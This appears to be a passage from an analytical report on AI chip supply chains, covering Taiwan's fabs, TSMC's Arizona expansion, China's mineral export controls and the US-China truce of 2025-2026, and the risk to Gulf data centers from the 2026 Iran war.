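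American export controls already keep many of the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, and each new restriction gives Beijing less reason to protect the factories that make them. China still has a great deal to lose, mainly its supply of other chips and its trade with the rest of the world.

Bloomberg Economics puts more weight on military and political reasons for Beijing's restraint. An invasion could fail, which would be a disaster for a Communist Party that has tied its legitimacy to unification. War would most likely start if Beijing came to believe that Taiwan was about to separate permanently. It might then attack despite the cost to its manufacturers.

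The American half of the argument is weaker. Dependence on Taiwan gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war, but fighting one would probably close the factories anyway. The RAND exercise suggests that American leaders could also see the economic cost as a reason to stay out. If China offered to keep supplying chips after a peaceful takeover, some people in Washington would have a reason to accept the takeover.

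Deep trade links used to reassure companies in East Asia because they made conflict more economically damaging. Lowy Institute's *The end of cheap peace in East Asia* argues that this assumption is ceasing to hold, since governments now use the same links to put pressure on one another. Taiwan's chip factories probably make war less likely by increasing the damage it would do, but they also give Beijing leverage. In an extreme case, China could blockade Taiwan and threaten the world's chip supply to discourage other countries from helping the island.

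### How far the Arizona factories help

TSMC's expansion in Arizona reduces American exposure to a loss of supply from Taiwan but does not remove it. The company expects about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometers and below to be in Arizona once the whole site is complete. If supply from Taiwan were lost after that, the United States would still have some of the most advanced logic dies instead of almost none.

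Dies from Arizona still need Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to become finished AI chips. A war could interrupt both the memory supply and the packaging, which remains concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC also develops its new processes in Taiwan, so the Arizona factories would have difficulty moving to newer ones without the engineers there.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that US policymakers celebrate the investment and jobs from factories that East Asian companies build in the United States but largely ignore how much the factories' supply chains depend on China. It proposes judging each investment partly by how independent of China its suppliers are.

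Other industries should benefit sooner. In the Bloomberg Economics report, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million German vehicles at risk in 2026. By 2030 the number would fall to about one million, as more advanced production opens in the United States and Europe.

As the United States becomes more self-sufficient in chips, one of its reasons to defend Taiwan weakens. Taiwan's government therefore has an interest in keeping the newest manufacturing processes at home, even though American customers would be safer with more of them outside Taiwan. This trade-off will be limited for several years, because the United States will still need most of the chips Taiwan makes.

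### China's hold on minerals

China's best leverage against American chip controls is its control of minerals. It dominates the refining of rare earths, gallium and germanium, and refining is harder to replace quickly than mining. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in motors, vehicles and precision machinery. Gallium is used in lasers, radar and power electronics, and germanium is used in optical fiber and infrared lenses.

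American chip factories also need some Chinese materials. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that just over 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers come from China, but China has some 90% of the rare earths needed to manufacture chips. US chipmakers can therefore depend seriously on China even if it accounts for a small share of their total spending.

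China first used this position against Japan in 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near disputed islands. China informally stopped rare earth exports, and Japan released the boat's captain. Japan then spent 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. Fifteen years later, it still depends on China for 60% of its rare earths, down from over 90%, according to *Chained to China*, a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

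China learned from the dispute as well. Smugglers had weakened the embargo, so the government reduced more than 100 rare earth producers to six by 2016 and later merged those. A law passed in 2020 brought its various export controls into one system, much like the American one. Since 2023, Beijing has often tightened that system soon after an American move:

| American step | Chinese step that followed |
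|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Licenses for gallium and germanium, July 2023 |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | Licenses for graphite, October 2023 |
| Chip controls, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, December 2024 |
| Tariffs, February 2025 | Licenses for tungsten, molybdenum and other metals, February 2025 |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths and related magnets, April 2025 |

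China's first three steps did not make Washington withdraw its chip controls. Its restrictions on rare earths had more effect because carmakers and defense companies had few substitutes for the magnets made from them. The commission says that fear of further escalation limited American policy options in 2025.

On October 9, 2025, China extended its export controls to five more rare earths, the technology for processing them, and items for lithium batteries. It also announced the rule that would have covered foreign-made magnets containing traces of Chinese metals. Ten days earlier, the United States had issued the Affiliates Rule. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that this rule extended the restrictions on a listed company to any business it owned at least half of. Without the rule, a Chinese company on the Entity List can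 keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

### The truce

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce within weeks. China agreed to suspend its October controls and issue general licenses that would let American users and their suppliers buy rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, cut tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspend measures against Chinese shipping, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

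China kept its licensing system and could tighten it again, so the White House was too optimistic when it called the licenses a "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. The United States also kept its main restrictions, since the published deal relaxed no existing control on AI chips.

Still, China got a real concession. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) calls the delay one of the administration's key concessions. The United States had expanded an export control, then put the expansion on hold after China threatened supplies of minerals that American factories needed. Tariffs, soybeans and fentanyl were part of the same bargain, so minerals may not have been the only reason for the delay, but the order of events is hard to explain without them.

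The two governments have since extended the truce by only about two months. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the Chinese measures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) covers the American rule. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the date for gallium and germanium.

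| Measure on hold | Imposed by | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | January 10, 2027 |
| Controls on certain critical minerals and related technology | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Additional 24% tariff on American goods | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | January 27, 2027 |

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and agreed to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A proposed $60 billion package of tariff cuts was also unfinished.

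The American rule on remote access took effect on the day of the meeting, so the threat to mineral supplies did not prevent Washington's largest new chip restriction of the year. Beijing did not immediately retaliate by restricting minerals, and on November 24, five days later, it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. It may have judged the truce more valuable than retaliation, or it may be waiting until January, when it can let the suspensions expire.

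Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, predicts that concern about Chinese retaliation will help keep the United States from committing fully to stricter controls. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits that view. China's control of mineral supplies has slowed and narrowed some American restrictions, but it has not ended the controls on AI chips.

### Compute in a war zone

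A supplier country can also make itself vulnerable by placing compute abroad. The Gulf states offered American companies money, land and energy. The UAE hoped to import 500,000 chips a year. At the average performance of Nvidia's 2026 chips, that would be almost two million H100-equivalents, or more than 8% of Nvidia's output for the year.

The Iran war of 2026 tested this strategy. In early March, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centers in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one of its sites in Bahrain. Cloud companies normally protect customers against fires and equipment failures by spreading their work across several buildings in a region. This helps much less when one attack can reach all of them. Chandran (2026), in *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it*, notes that the conflict has pushed companies to consider how to protect their data.

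Shipping also suffered in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf that carries much of the region's oil and gas. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, rose above $100 a barrel, and forecasters cut their estimates of world economic growth in 2026 by 0.7 percentage points, according to Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi were still discussing how to return oil shipments to normal.

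The disruption also reached the chip supply chain. Chmura warned of shortages of energy and helium in Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, and Qatar, in the Gulf, is one of the largest producers, so a war near the data centers could also threaten chip production in Taiwan.

In April, Epoch AI judged that even a prolonged crisis in the strait probably would not derail the growth of compute, though it could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an AI chip, and most compute is far from the Gulf. The forecast about compute growth has held up so far, since American technology companies have kept raising their spending.

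The investment risk extends to companies outside the region, because Gulf funds have helped to finance American AI developers and data centers. A government that has to repair ports and buy air defenses may have less money to invest in them. But the war did not end the UAE's plans. Washington eased chip exports to the country in July, partly as a reward for its military help, and so encouraged it to put more American chips within range of Iranian drones.
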